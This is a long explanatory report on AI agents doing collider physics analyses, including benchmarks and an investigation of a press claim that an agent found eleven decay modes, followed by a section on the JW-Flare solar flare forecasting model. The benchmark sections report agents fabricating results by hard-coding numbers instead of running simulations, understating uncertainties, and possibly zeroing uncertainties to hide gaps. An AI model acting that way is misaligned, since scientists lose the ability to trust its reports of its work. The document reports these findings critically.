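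The eight models date from 2024 to mid-2026, and even the best of them was not the strongest available. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out. It put the model's overall ability at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on the Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 and the six other models tested.

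The DrSai benchmark does not measure what the stronger models of late 2026 could do in particle physics. They might make fewer formatting errors, but a workflow with twelve fixed steps would reveal little else about their abilities. In May 2026, Ke Li said the team was finishing the third version and would study its performance more comprehensively.

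## Other AI agents that analyse collider data

Other groups have tried stronger models than DrSai's on collider data, usually specifying much less of the work in advance. By late 2026, their agents had carried out whole analyses of real collisions and produced at least one measurement that nobody had published before, so an agent could plausibly help find new decay modes. But in tests with hidden answers, agents often reported uncertainties that were too small, which is a serious fault in any system meant to make discoveries.

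### From a theory to an exclusion limit

ColliderAgent, developed mainly at Peking University, starts from a theory rather than data. The user describes a hypothetical particle in ordinary language and supplies the theory's Lagrangian, the formula for how its particles interact. The agent simulates the collisions that would produce the particle and works out which versions of the theory are ruled out by existing measurements.

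*An End-to-end Architecture for Collider Physics and Beyond* (Qiu, Cai and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system in which a lead agent divides the job among several others, each with instructions for one kind of standard physics software. One of them turns the Lagrangian into a model file, then checks the file's syntax and mathematical consistency before any large simulation starts. If a check fails, the agent reads the error message, corrects the file and tries again. Other agents simulate the collisions and the detector, select events and calculate the limits.

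Nobody steps in during a run, but the prompts contain a lot of expert help. In one test, the program that simulates particle showers could not handle electrons from inside a proton, so the prompt included an instruction to replace them with photons first, a trick a newcomer to the field would be unlikely to know.

Qiu and colleagues' main examples are four published studies that ColliderAgent reproduced. The hardest compared simulated signals with published data from ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), to rule out some versions of a particle called a leptoquark. Another scanned two properties of a hypothetical particle at three masses. ColliderAgent finished that scan in hours, and the team says it would take weeks by hand. The team plots the new curves over the published ones to show that they agree.

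ColliderAgent is useful to theorists but only loosely related to finding decay modes, because it does not select events from real detector records, where misidentified particles and detector faults cause much of the difficulty.

### Whole analyses of real collisions

ALEPH, a CERN detector that recorded electron–positron collisions in the 1990s, is more comparable to BESIII, though its collisions had about 30 times the energy that BESIII uses to make J/ψ particles. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, measure thrust using 1.37 million ALEPH collisions from 1994. Thrust describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis.

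The agents wrote all the code, while physicists set each goal, reviewed the output and approved the important choices. A check of the particles' directions showed an unexpected excess, which the team traced to one region of the detector. The final result agreed well with ALEPH's 2004 measurement over most of the thrust range and differed most at the highest values.

In *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar division of labour to measure how often collisions produce J/ψ particles. Physicists gave Codex instructions for each of five stages, from reading earlier papers to estimating uncertainties, and reviewed its work after each one. Codex searched 52 million proton collisions from 2010 for J/ψ particles that decayed into two muons. No suitable simulation was public, so the agent set up CMS's old software and simulated 238,180 of these decays.

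Codex obtained results for 39 of the 44 combinations of momentum and direction in CMS's published analysis. The ratios of its results to the published values averaged 1.000, but they had a spread of 0.215, and one was only 0.52. Much of this scatter is probably statistical, because the agent used about 8 percent as much data as CMS.

Both teams gave their agents the published papers at the start. This is reasonable, but it makes the agents' agreement with those papers less impressive, because people and agents tend to stop looking for mistakes once a result matches the expected answer.

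Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues make the strongest case for autonomy in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026). Their system, Just Furnish Context, gives Claude Code a short request and a general description of how physicists carry out an analysis. The agents choose the method, write the code and review each other's work. They keep the decisive part of the data hidden until the method is ready, then test the method on 10 percent of that data. A person must approve the analysis before the agents use the rest. Each analysis takes about 10 hours on a subscription costing about $200 a month.

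The June version of the paper covers six analyses, five with ALEPH data and one with CMS data, all run with Claude Opus 4.8. The team could compare nine numbers with reference values, and eight of them were within two standard errors. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard errors too low because the agents had not fully corrected for how their selection efficiency varied with collision energy.

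The CMS analysis measured a known decay, that of a Higgs boson into two tau leptons. The agents found a rate of 1.20 ± 1.13 times the predicted one, while CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. The two results agree, but the agents' result is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. The agents could not have discovered this decay with the public data they had, which were only part of what CMS used.

The agents' first result from the full data was 0.34 ± 1.20. They then replaced an arbitrary assumption about the main background with a measurement of it, which raised the result to 1.20. The new method was better, and the change was smaller than the uncertainty. But physicists hide the data to avoid changing an analysis after seeing the result.

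### A measurement with no earlier answer

One of the ALEPH analyses produced what Moreno and colleagues believe is the first new particle physics measurement made autonomously by an AI agent. The measurement maps the angle and momentum of the particles that quarks emit as they fly apart. Physicists call this map the Lund jet plane, and nobody had published one for electron–positron collisions before. The agents found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 emissions.

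The first draft claimed that the data ruled out standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewing agents found that this claim relied on an oversimplified treatment of the uncertainties and had it removed. The largest uncertainty is still hard to check, because only one simulated sample includes the full detector. Moreno and colleagues therefore call the result a candidate for other physicists to verify.

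This is good evidence that an agent can do more than copy a known answer. But quarks certainly emit particles, so the agents only had to measure how many and where. To find a new decay mode, an agent must first establish that there is any signal at all.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested AI agents on finding hidden signals in simulated LHC collisions. The agents did better with OpenAI's GPT-5 than with its GPT-4 series. Moreno and colleagues describe the agents' methods as comparable to the best that people had designed. But the test data were much simpler than a real experiment's and left out detector calibration.

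### Tests with hidden answers

*Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on ten tasks based on published CMS searches for new particles. For each task, the agent had 2.5 hours to predict, without human help, how many signal events CMS should see in each bar of a histogram. The team counted an error of up to about 33 percent as a success, the worst result from a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7. On average over repeated runs, GPT-5.5 met that standard on three tasks and Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, on two.

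The agents were much better at getting the shape of the histogram right than the total number of events. Judged on shape alone, GPT-5.5 would have met the same standard on seven tasks. Agents got totals wrong by, for example, using the production rate for the wrong particle mass. A similar mistake at BESIII would make a branching fraction wrong but leave the peak of a new decay mode visible.

Another AI model reviewed 364 runs and judged that the agents had made up the results in 6 percent of them. Most of those runs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In some cases the agent had written numbers into the code instead of running a simulation.

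*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) gives the strongest reason for caution because it tests much newer models and scores their uncertainties. Each agent had up to 7.5 hours to develop an analysis program on a public simulated dataset. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 10 to 40 hidden datasets with different true values and detector behaviour. An agent that had memorised the Higgs boson's mass of 125 GeV would fail on a dataset where the mass was 115 GeV. Some datasets could contain no signal, a case that DrSai's main test did not include.

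For each dataset, the main part of the penalty is

Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1)

where σ is the agent's uncertainty, σ_ref is the uncertainty in an expert's analysis, and z is the agent's error divided by σ. The score is e^(−2Δ), using the average penalty, before deductions for things such as a poor fit. Suppose an agent's uncertainty is three times the expert's, and honestly so. It would score about 11 percent. If it were as accurate as the expert but reported only a third of the uncertainty, z² would average 9 and the score would be about 0.3 percent. Overconfidence costs far more than imprecision.

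Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60 percent of the expert's score, GPT-6 Astra 38 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 31 percent. No model with downloadable weights averaged more than 10 percent. Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. Prompts that included an expert's plan did no better than prompts with only some physics background.

Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. On a Higgs boson measurement, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89 percent in its best run but averaged 49 percent. On a task to calibrate jets (sprays of particles), six runs of Gemini 4 Argon beat the expert. The best models can do expert work, but a physicist cannot yet count on it from any single run.

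All six physicists who wrote the Just Furnish Context paper also worked on *HEP-Ex-Bench*, so this caution does not come from sceptics. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), an account of an ATLAS measurement, similarly said in August that AI systems were still worse than a competent researcher at extracting physics from data, but that the gap was "not very wide".

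### Fixed templates or free coding

DrSai's second version, with its templates and fixed plan, is nearly the opposite of Just Furnish Context. Each design makes some mistakes less likely and others harder to catch:

| | Fixed templates | Free coding |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses it can do | Those the developers planned for | Any that the model can program |
| Common mistakes | Wrong or missing settings | Code that runs but has faulty physics |
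| What physicists must check | The settings and how the steps fit together | The method and all the new code |
| A mistake in the basic code | Affects every analysis that uses it | Often affects only one analysis |
| Benefit from a stronger model | Limited by the templates | Potentially large |

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains why an agent's work is easier to check when it uses software that experts have already tested. The experts then only need to check that the agent chose the right software, gave it the right settings and combined it sensibly with other software. If the agent writes new code each time, they have to check that code each time. Tested programs can still go wrong when combined, for instance if they use different units or count events differently.

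In the Higgs analysis, the agents were free to write their own code rather than follow a fixed template. They wrote a faulty test of how well their model fitted the data, which made every fit look nearly perfect. After they switched to the standard test, the main fit passed only narrowly. A tested template would have prevented this mistake, but it might not have allowed the agents to add a measurement of the main background.

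Cui and colleagues warn that an agent without guidance may also hide gaps in an analysis by setting an uncertainty to zero when it lacks the information to estimate it. Their rule is to list every missing uncertainty. DrSai could apply the same rule, since it also leaves out several uncertainties.

Menzo and colleagues recommend letting agents write code freely while a method is new, then turning the parts that work into tested components. DrSai's third version moves towards this approach by combining a general coding agent with HepScript and reusable tools, and it seems better suited to discovery than the twelve-step plan.

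The third version's default language model, DeepSeek V4, is a greater concern. A related model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored below 10 percent in 29 of its 36 runs in *HEP-Ex-Bench*. DrSai's tools could raise such scores considerably, since the benchmark included runs with extra written guidance but none with a set of tested BESIII components. A blind test of DrSai with several models would show how much the tools help.

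*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (November 2026), which used simulated data for a proposed Chinese collider, concludes that reliability comes from separating an agent's exploration from the standard of evidence for a result. In a search for new decay modes, an agent could explore hundreds of possible channels in simulated data and propose criteria for selecting events in each. Physicists would then fix the criteria, apply them to the real data and record every channel searched.

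## What supports the claim of eleven new decay modes

There is no public list of the decay modes that Global Times credited to DrSai, and no public record of every channel searched. The best evidence about the claim is therefore what DrSai's developers told other physicists in the months around the launch. They said both before and after the launch that their first results from real data were still to come.

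### What the developers said

On 17 April 2026, eleven days before the launch, Ke Li gave a talk about searches for new physics at colliders. Li said that DrSai was working on real data and that the team expected "the first real results using Dr.Sai" at the end of the year. The working system was still the prototype from mid-2025, and the team wanted its successor ready by summer. Li can't have been playing down exaggerated press reports, because the talk came before them.

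Li Xundian published the claim on 29 April. A week later, China Daily covered the subject again in *Novel AI model to advance research and redefine innovation landscape* (Li Menghan, 2026). The article opened with the Beijing Spectrometer and quoted Liu Beijiang again, but it still did not mention any new decay modes.

Ke Li gave an updated version of the April talk on 17 May. The team still planned to release its first physics results by the end of 2026 and expected the "first real experimental measurements done by AI" soon. It is hard to see how DrSai could have made eleven discoveries before its first real measurement, even if the team has results it has not yet released.

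The later talks are consistent with this. In July, Tong Liu said that "the first analysis is ongoing", meaning the measurement of the R value at 1.9 GeV. In August, Liu (2026) still called this the first analysis in *DrSai, towards automatic discovery*, and listed a search for unknown decay modes under further work. The press had reported such modes as found more than three months earlier. In early December the team still had a few weeks to meet its own deadline.

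The DrSai paper agrees with the talks. It says that the use of DrSai in real physics analyses "is in progress". The version with this sentence cites the HepScript paper from May 2026, so the team was still describing the work this way after the launch. The DrSai paper also describes the test on simulated J/ψ decays as the team's first use of DrSai for autonomous research.

Two abstracts for a conference in Bangkok in late May do not mention new decay modes either. Liu and colleagues promised to demonstrate simple analyses, and Ke Li (2026) presented DrSai in *Towards AI scientists* as a blueprint for what an AI scientist might look like. These omissions are weaker evidence because speakers usually submit abstracts well before a conference.

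### What BESIII and its home institute published

BESIII reported at least 17 new decay modes between July and October 2026. Chinese Academy of Sciences grant XDA0480600, which paid for work on DrSai, is listed in the acknowledgements of some of these papers: Ablikim and colleagues' July paper, the August paper *First measurements of the branching fractions of J/ψ and ψ(3686) → Σ⁰Σ̄⁰η* and the October paper *Measurements of the branching fractions of χcJ → Σ⁰Σ̄⁰η*.

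The shared grant number shows only that DrSai and BESIII have a common funder. Zhao reports that one of the academy's priority programmes supports ScienceOne, which probably explains the match. The BESIII acknowledgements are nearly identical and list dozens of grants, including European ones, because BESIII thanks the funders of the whole collaboration. It also thanks the staff of the collider and the computing centre, but not an AI agent.

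The English news page of the Institute of High Energy Physics, where DrSai's developers work, has no headlines about DrSai or its decay modes from spring and summer 2026. Its headlines from that period include BESIII's identification of X(2370) as a particle made largely of gluons, the first physics result from the Jiangmen neutrino observatory, and visits by a Russian minister and the president of a Thai university. A single new mode might be too minor for this page, but eleven found by an AI agent would surely have been more newsworthy than those visits.

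### Where the number may have come from

Neither the academy nor the DrSai team appears to have publicly explained the figure, so any explanation of where it came from is inference. DrSai may have found candidates that BESIII was still reviewing, or it may have been credited with modes that physicists found. The figure may also refer to decays in simulated data, or an imprecise summary may have described something else as a discovery.

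The eleven decay modes may be candidates still under review, and Ke Li's talks give this explanation some support. In both April and May, Li said that DrSai was working on real data and that "several studies" were in internal review. Outsiders would not expect to see a list of candidates, since BESIII must approve even preliminary results and only its members can use DrSai. Unconfirmed candidates would also explain the vague count of "more than 11". The lack of a paper by December is weak evidence against this explanation, because one of BESIII's quicker analyses took nine months to get through review.

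However, Li mentioned the studies in a summary that also covered other AI projects. The only study that Li's April slides mark as under internal review is about the trigger, the system that decides which collisions to record. It uses a small neural network to reject beam background in less than 300 nanoseconds and doesn't involve finding decay modes. Tong Liu's description of the R value as the first analysis is an even bigger problem for the claim. The decay modes could have come from a quick look at some data that the team doesn't count as an analysis, but that wouldn't be enough to establish them.

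BESIII physicists had found plenty of new modes themselves that someone could have credited to DrSai by mistake. Given how long review takes, they had probably found most of the 17 modes published from July to October before the launch. The term "AI" is also used loosely in this field. In *Prospects of AI application at BESIII*, a February talk to the collaboration, Liu Beijiang (2026) traced machine learning in particle physics back to the small neural networks of the 1990s. Someone writing a briefing about AI at BESIII could have credited DrSai with results from any of these methods.

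The Chinese wording also allows this explanation, because it can also mean decay modes of new particles. In 2026, BESIII physicists reported several new decay modes of X(2370), a fairly new particle. But Li Xundian credited DrSai by name, and nothing connects a particular set of eleven modes with the announcement. This explanation is possible mainly because BESIII finds so many modes.

The simulated J/ψ test comes closest to the claimed number. He and colleagues' results table lists twelve decays, consisting of the ten main channels and the two with an extra pion pair. Twelve fits "more than 11", though the wording is odd. Ke Li's slides also describe the simulated sample as containing all known J/ψ decays plus "new physics signals", which a publicist could easily have turned into new decay modes.

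If so, the mistake was serious. The team had planted only four of the twelve signals, and the rest were ordinary decays. Ting's group discovered the J/ψ through one of these ordinary decays, into an electron and a positron. Three of the four planted decays violate conservation laws in the standard theory, so finding even one of them in real collisions would be a major discovery. The match in number may be a coincidence, though.

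A journalist's loose summary could explain the words "new" and "found", but not the number. The journalist is unlikely to have made up eleven, so it probably came from the launch briefing. Another part of the same sentence clearly overstated what DrSai can do. Li Xundian wrote that DrSai had solved the problem of analysing complex data with high background, and the English version, as *China's New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* reprinted it, also stressed the noisy data. Yet the published version of DrSai can't handle peaking backgrounds.

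The word "channel" may have added to the confusion. Physicists use it for decay modes, but also for the sets of particles that a collision produces directly. The channels in the R measurement are of the second kind, because the hadrons come directly from electron-positron annihilation rather than from the decay of a particle such as the J/ψ. Ke Li listed the R measurement as under way in April. If DrSai had worked through about a dozen channels by then, a briefing could have mislabelled them as decay modes.

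The most likely explanation is that DrSai processed about a dozen decays or channels, in simulated data or in unfinished work on real data, and somebody between the laboratory and the newspaper described them as discoveries. This is consistent with everything the developers told other physicists and doesn't require any hidden results. There could still be real candidates under review, but the developers' timetable makes that less likely.

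The collaboration could settle the matter fairly easily. BESIII's public list of papers shows when each analysis entered its review system. A paper would be strong evidence for the claim if it reported new modes, described DrSai's part in finding them and entered review before 28 April 2026. Even a list of the modes would help, because physicists could check which were already known and which papers reported the others.

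### When an agent deserves the credit

Even if BESIII publishes eleven new modes from a DrSai analysis, it will not be obvious that DrSai discovered them. That depends on who chose the decays, who set the rules for selecting events and who judged whether the fit was good. People had a large part in all three decisions in the work that the team has described:

| Decision | Simulated J/ψ test | R measurement at 1.9 GeV |
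|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Physicists named each decay | The team listed the channels |
| How to select events | Language models filled in templates written by physicists, who could change key settings | Agents write the code and draw on earlier BESIII analyses; an expert guides the first measurement |
| Whether the result is right | The team compared it with the known value | Physicists check it, and BESIII will review it |

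Ke Li distinguishes between an "AI partner", which works from a person's commands and feedback, and an "AI scientist", which needs only a high-level goal. Ke Li said in May that the team could build an AI partner in 2026 and would then aim for an AI scientist. Global Times called ScienceOne 100 an "AI scientist" system, but Zhang Jiajun had told Li Xundian only that it showed the early form of one.

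BESIII's earlier work suggests how physicists would normally assign the credit. When a graph neural network enabled BESIII to observe a rare Λc⁺ decay, Peking University credited two professors' research groups and their partners, and described the network as a method they had introduced. By that convention, if a physicist specifies a decay and DrSai measures it, the physicist gets credit for the discovery. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of DrSai in *AI agents, language, deep learning, and the next revolution in science*, writing that the approach "does not replace human scientists but extends their cognitive reach".

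However, a supervisor often chooses the decay that a doctoral student studies, and the student still gets credit for the work, as two students did for the Λc⁺ result. There is a good argument that if an agent did as much as those students, it would be inconsistent to call it just a tool.

The main difference between DrSai and a student is that the student also has to defend the result. BESIII's referees can ask why the student chose a particular background curve, and the student must answer, run further checks and sometimes admit a mistake. DrSai can draft the memo for the referees, but a physicist has to answer their questions.

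An agent would have a much stronger claim to a discovery if a physicist gave it only a parent particle, and it then worked out which decays were possible, chose the promising ones, designed the selections with simulated data and found a signal that nobody had told it to expect. Physicists could still check the result before publication, as they do with each other's work.

DrSai's logs would be the best evidence of who did what. According to He and colleagues, the system saves snapshots of the agents' messages, reasoning and tool use. If the team published these for even one new mode, other physicists could see who proposed the decay, who changed the selection and how many versions failed first.

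### The planned scan

DrSai could still find many new decay modes. Ke Li points out that physicists usually search for new particles in one process at a time, because they lack the people to cover more. The team wants DrSai to search systematically through all possible processes.

Tong Liu has proposed searching for new decay modes of the h_c, another particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark. Two theoretical methods give very different predictions for how often it decays into light hadrons, 8.8 ± 0.8 percent of the time and 48 ± 7 percent. Physicists can test these predictions without finding every decay, because the branching fractions of separate modes add up to a minimum for the total. Even modes of little interest on their own would therefore be useful. If the modes found so far added up to clearly more than 10.4 percent, which is two standard errors above the lower prediction,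 that prediction would probably be wrong.

The R measurement will show how well the approach works in practice. Liu's slides list about 50 possible channels, or about 40 without the smallest. Liu estimates that these would traditionally take 40 doctoral students a year each, while one student with DrSai could do them in a month. That would cut the labour by a factor of 480. The estimate looks optimistic, since the measurement was under way in April and still unfinished in August, though the team was also building the third version of DrSai during that time.

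Eight of the listed channels already have BESIII analysis numbers, so physicists have worked on them before. The team could test DrSai by withholding those results until it had finished its own analysis, then comparing its results with the physicists'. Agreement on real data would be much better evidence than agreement in a simulation.

Working on many channels at once also helps with cross-feed, in which events from one channel pass the selection for another. If N_j is the number of events produced in channel j, and ε_ij is the share of them that pass the selection for channel i, the expected number of events selected for channel i is

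n_i = Σ_j ε_ij N_j

With one such equation for each channel, physicists can solve for all the true numbers together. Suppose a rare decay is absent, but 3 percent of the 100,000 events from a common channel look like it. The selection for the rare decay would then contain 3,000 false events. In a joint analysis, physicists can calculate that number from the size of the common channel and conclude that the rare decay is absent.

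The method depends on the 3 percent being accurate. If the true share were 3.3 percent, the 300 unexplained events would look like a new decay at more than 5σ if the physicists ignored the uncertainty on the share. The scan would need to measure such shares with real data wherever it could, especially where the detector confuses pions and kaons. Cross-feed from a channel missing from the list would also leave unexplained events, and DrSai could not correct for it.

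Ke Li's group is also developing a search that does not need a list of channels. A neural network learns what events look like at one collision energy and flags unusual events at another. It could reveal a new particle that appears only at certain energies, but it would miss one that appears equally in all the data. Li said in both April and May that the team was still finalising the prototype, so this project probably did not produce the eleven modes either.

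A successful scan would give BESIII's reviewers much more work. If DrSai produced 40 separate analyses in a month, BESIII would need about 120 referee assignments, roughly a third of the current yearly total. Combining related channels in one paper would reduce that number, but referees would still have to check the selection and backgrounds for each new mode.

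## How the Jinwu agent forecasts solar flares

The flare claim is easier to trace than the decay claim. In November 2025, five months before the launch of ScienceOne 100, a team at the National Astronomical Observatories, the Academy's astronomy institute, published a forecasting model called JinWu-Flare, or JW-Flare. On its test data, the model had a TSS of 0.95 and identified every X-class case. Li Xundian later reported the same two figures for Jinwu. *JW-Flare* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does not mention ScienceOne 100, so the model's link to the Jinwu agent is an inference, but the matching name, institution and scores strongly support it.

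### What a flare forecast predicts

A flare forecast gives the chance that a flare of at least a certain class will start within a set time, often 24 hours. Detecting a flare after it starts is too late for many purposes, because its X-rays travel at the speed of light and reach Earth with the first sign of the eruption.

Most forecasts deal with one active region at a time, meaning an area of strong magnetic field, usually around a group of sunspots. An older method starts from the appearance of the sunspots. As Shao and colleagues recount, Bloomfield and colleagues calculated in 2012 how often each type of sunspot group had produced flares, and used the average rate, λ, to estimate a probability:

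P = 1 − e^(−λ)

For example, if groups of one type produced an average of 0.2 X-class flares a day, the chance of at least one in the next 24 hours would be about 18 percent.

A probability lets users decide for themselves when to act. Suppose it costs 10,000 dollars to protect a satellite for a day, and a flare would do 200,000 dollars of damage to an unprotected one. Protection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flare is above 5 percent. A power company with different costs would choose a different threshold, but a yes-or-no forecast applies the same threshold to every user.

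To train a model, researchers need past images of active regions, each labelled with what happened next. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-FD_V2*, give the rule for the Jinwu team's newest dataset. For a window of h hours, an image taken at time t counts as a flare case if

Begin − h ≤ t < Begin

where Begin is the time the flare starts. If a flare starts at 16:44 on 14 May and the window is 24 hours, every image of that region from 16:44 on 13 May until just before the eruption is a flare case. With an image every 12 minutes, a single flare can produce 120 such cases, most of them nearly identical.

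Even so, flare cases are rare. Of the 1.6 million training images in this dataset, 0.42 percent were taken less than 24 hours before an X-class flare, and only 0.02 percent less than an hour before one. A one-hour warning would be more precise, but a model has far fewer examples to learn from.

### Why the timing is hard to predict

Flares get their energy from magnetic fields. Moving gas near the Sun's surface drags and twists these fields. A twisted field stores more energy than an untwisted one, as a twisted rubber band does. In a flare, the field suddenly rearranges into a simpler shape and releases part of the extra energy.

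Forecasters look for signs that a region has stored a lot of energy. One is a long or complicated neutral line, the boundary between areas where the magnetic field points out of the Sun and areas where it points in. Another is a sharp change in the field across this line.

It is easier to tell from these signs that a region could erupt than when it will. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported in 2026 that researchers at the University of Jordan and University College London found this with a model that forecasts strong flares from ten types of solar image. Some of the model's false alarms came from regions that seemed ready to erupt but did not within 24 hours. Large, complex sunspot groups sometimes produced only weak C-class flares.

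The measurements are incomplete too. Much of the energy builds up in the corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere, but instruments measure the magnetic field best at the visible surface below it. Physicists also lack a clear picture of how the field in the lower atmosphere changes during a flare. In November 2026, Gan Xiao reported in China Science Daily that AIMS, a Chinese infrared telescope, had detected the field weakening beneath the bright ribbons of an X1.5 flare. This result does not address what triggers a flare. AIMS can measure the field to within 10 gauss, compared with around 100 for traditional methods. (Earth's field is about half a gauss at the surface.)

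### From magnetic maps to a yes or no

JW-Flare forecasts solar flares from magnetograms, which are maps of the Sun's magnetic field. Each forecast uses 15 maps of one active region, made 12 minutes apart over about three hours. The maps come from an instrument on NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, a satellite that has observed the Sun since 2010.

The maps show only the part of the field that points towards or away from Earth. Much of the twist is in the sideways part, so JW-Flare has to rely on indirect signs of the twist, such as the shape of the neutral line.

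The software first turns each map into a grey image. It limits the field strength B to between −200 and +200 gauss, then calculates the brightness of each pixel:

I = (B + 200) × 255/400

A field of zero becomes mid-grey, and anything at or above 200 gauss becomes white. Weak fields and neutral lines therefore stand out, but an area of 300 gauss looks the same as a sunspot core of 2,500 gauss. In the 2026 dataset paper, Shao and colleagues tried ten limits with another image model. The best limit depended on the class of flare, so they chose 800 gauss as a compromise.

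The model also gets a text prompt with two measurements of the region: the length of the neutral line and the total magnetic flux, counting both directions as positive. The prompt sets out four steps for analysing the maps, then limits the answer to "A: Flare" or "B: None". The team trained separate versions for flares of at least class C, M5 and X, all with a 24-hour window.

JW-Flare is built on Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images and text. Its image encoder divides each map into small patches and converts them into the same kind of numerical units the model uses for words. The language model then processes the maps, measurements and instructions together and produces the letter A or B.

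The team adapted the model to flares with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They left the image encoder as it was and added a small correction to each large table of numbers, W, in the language model:

W_new = W + BA

B and A are much smaller tables than W. If W had 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it would contain 9 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, B and A together would contain only 48,000. Because so few numbers change, a single graphics card could train the M5 and X versions in about 15 hours and the C version in about 52.

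JW-Flare answers one multiple-choice question. It does not choose steps or call tools, so it is not an agent in the same sense as DrSai. Global Times may have used "agent" loosely or meant a larger system. The team uses the name Jinwu for a series of models that also answer questions about solar physics, classify sunspots and predict how magnetic fields will change.

### How the training made up for rare flares

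Shao and colleagues trained and tested JW-Flare on a public collection of 950,047 magnetograms from May 2010 to December 2018. Only about 0.4 percent of the test samples were X-class cases, so a model that always answered "None" would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

To prevent this, the team used each X-class case in the training data 30 times and kept only a tenth of the cases without a flare. This gave the model equal numbers of both. A version trained without this balancing correctly forecast only six X-class cases.

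The balancing also makes the model much more likely to predict a flare. Together, the two changes give X-class cases 300 times their natural weight, so an ideal model trained this way would be undecided between A and B when the real chance of an X-class flare was only about 1 in 300. This very cautious threshold may be sensible for someone who must not miss a flare, but users can't easily change it because they get a letter instead of a probability.

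Shao and colleagues argue that the language model's general knowledge of solar physics also helps. They found that the parts of a language model associated with the Sun and magnetic fields became active when it processed data about active regions. This is weak evidence, since any text about the Sun would probably activate them. In a more direct test, the model missed only a few more X-class cases when the two measurements or the step-by-step instructions were left out. A comparison with a model of the same size that had never been trained on solar physics would be more convincing.

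### What remains undisclosed

The launch reports don't describe Jinwu's design, so it is unclear whether ScienceOne 100 contains JW-Flare exactly as published. The team may have retrained it on newer data or replaced the Alibaba model with one from ScienceOne. No public source describes how Jinwu receives live data or whether it issues daily forecasts.

In the state television report, Shuai and Chu said that the astronomy work relied on data under China's own control and would use data from Chinese instruments to forecast flares. JW-Flare learned from NASA's maps, so the system they described may differ from it. The team did test a single-map version of JW-Flare on data from two Chinese instruments, a 35-centimetre telescope at the Huairou station near Beijing and the Academy's solar satellite, ASO-S. However, every sample in those two tests came before a flare, so the tests could not reveal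 any false alarms.

The newer dataset, which may show where the project is heading, covers 2011 to 2025 and contains about 2 million magnetograms of 3,083 active regions, each with 29 measurements. Researchers can choose among seven forecast windows, from one hour to three days. All the images of a region go into either the training data or the test data, so a model cannot do well just by recognising a region it was trained on.

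The team published this version in August 2026, too late for the April launch. An earlier version had left out many flares because the software kept only those marked with a plus sign in the US flare lists. The corrected version has 103,626 images taken less than 24 hours before a flare of class M or above, up from 74,000. Shao and colleagues tested four simpler models on the new data but not JW-Flare, which would have been the most interesting one to test.

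The dataset also leaves out regions more than 60 degrees east or west of the centre of the Sun's disc, where the maps become distorted. That excludes a third of the visible longitudes. JW-Flare's data likewise come from regions near the centre. An X-class flare near the edge can still disrupt radio on Earth, so a complete warning service would need another way to forecast flares there.

### The autonomous telescope

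Li Xundian also reported that Jinwu had created a system that lets telescopes observe autonomously. *Scientific-Intention Driven Embodied Intelligent Solar Telescope* (Lin, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea. Its first author, Lin Jiaben, is also the corresponding author of the JW-Flare paper. In the plan, a model forecasts a flare from live magnetic data, and the system schedules a telescope to observe the region. The system then reinforces the model if the flare occurs, or rebuilds or retrains it if not.

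That last rule would need some care, because when a good forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of a flare, there should be no flare seven times out of ten. One quiet day is therefore no reason to retrain the model, and the system would have to judge its forecasts over many days. It would also need data on regions it had not chosen to observe, or it would never learn from the flares it missed. Satellites that measure X-rays from the whole Sun could provide that data.

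Lin and colleagues present the telescope as a concept. Their prototype kept a telescope filter at a constant temperature. Language-model agents read the literature, wrote control software and revised it until the temperature stayed within 0.0015 °C of the 32.7 °C target. The prototype was a useful test of automated engineering, but it did not involve flares.

The team has since installed a control system called JW-ASTClaw on a solar telescope at Ganyu, on China's east coast. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, say that they deployed it in April 2026, the month of the ScienceOne 100 launch. Three agents check for clouds, poor images and flares. A central program, which uses the Chinese language model MiniMax M2.7, weighs their advice and chooses what the telescope should do. The system at Ganyu differs from the planned loop at every step:

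| Step | The plan | The system at Ganyu |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Forecast a flare from live magnetic data | Find active regions and detect flares that have started |
| Act | Send a telescope to observe the region | Change the observing mode of a telescope that already covers the whole Sun |
| Observe | Record whether the flare occurs | Take an image every two seconds once a flare starts |
| Learn | Improve or rebuild the forecasting model | Change how much weight the agents give to past experience |

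This is still useful to solar physicists. The telescope normally takes images of the layer above the Sun's surface every three minutes, which is too slow to follow the start of a flare. Its fast mode takes images more often and uses five exposure levels, so that the brightest parts are not overexposed.

But detecting a flare is much easier than forecasting one a day ahead. Tong and colleagues give an example in which an agent reports a "high-probability active region". They do not describe a model that could calculate such a probability over 24 hours, and they do not name JW-Flare as part of the system.

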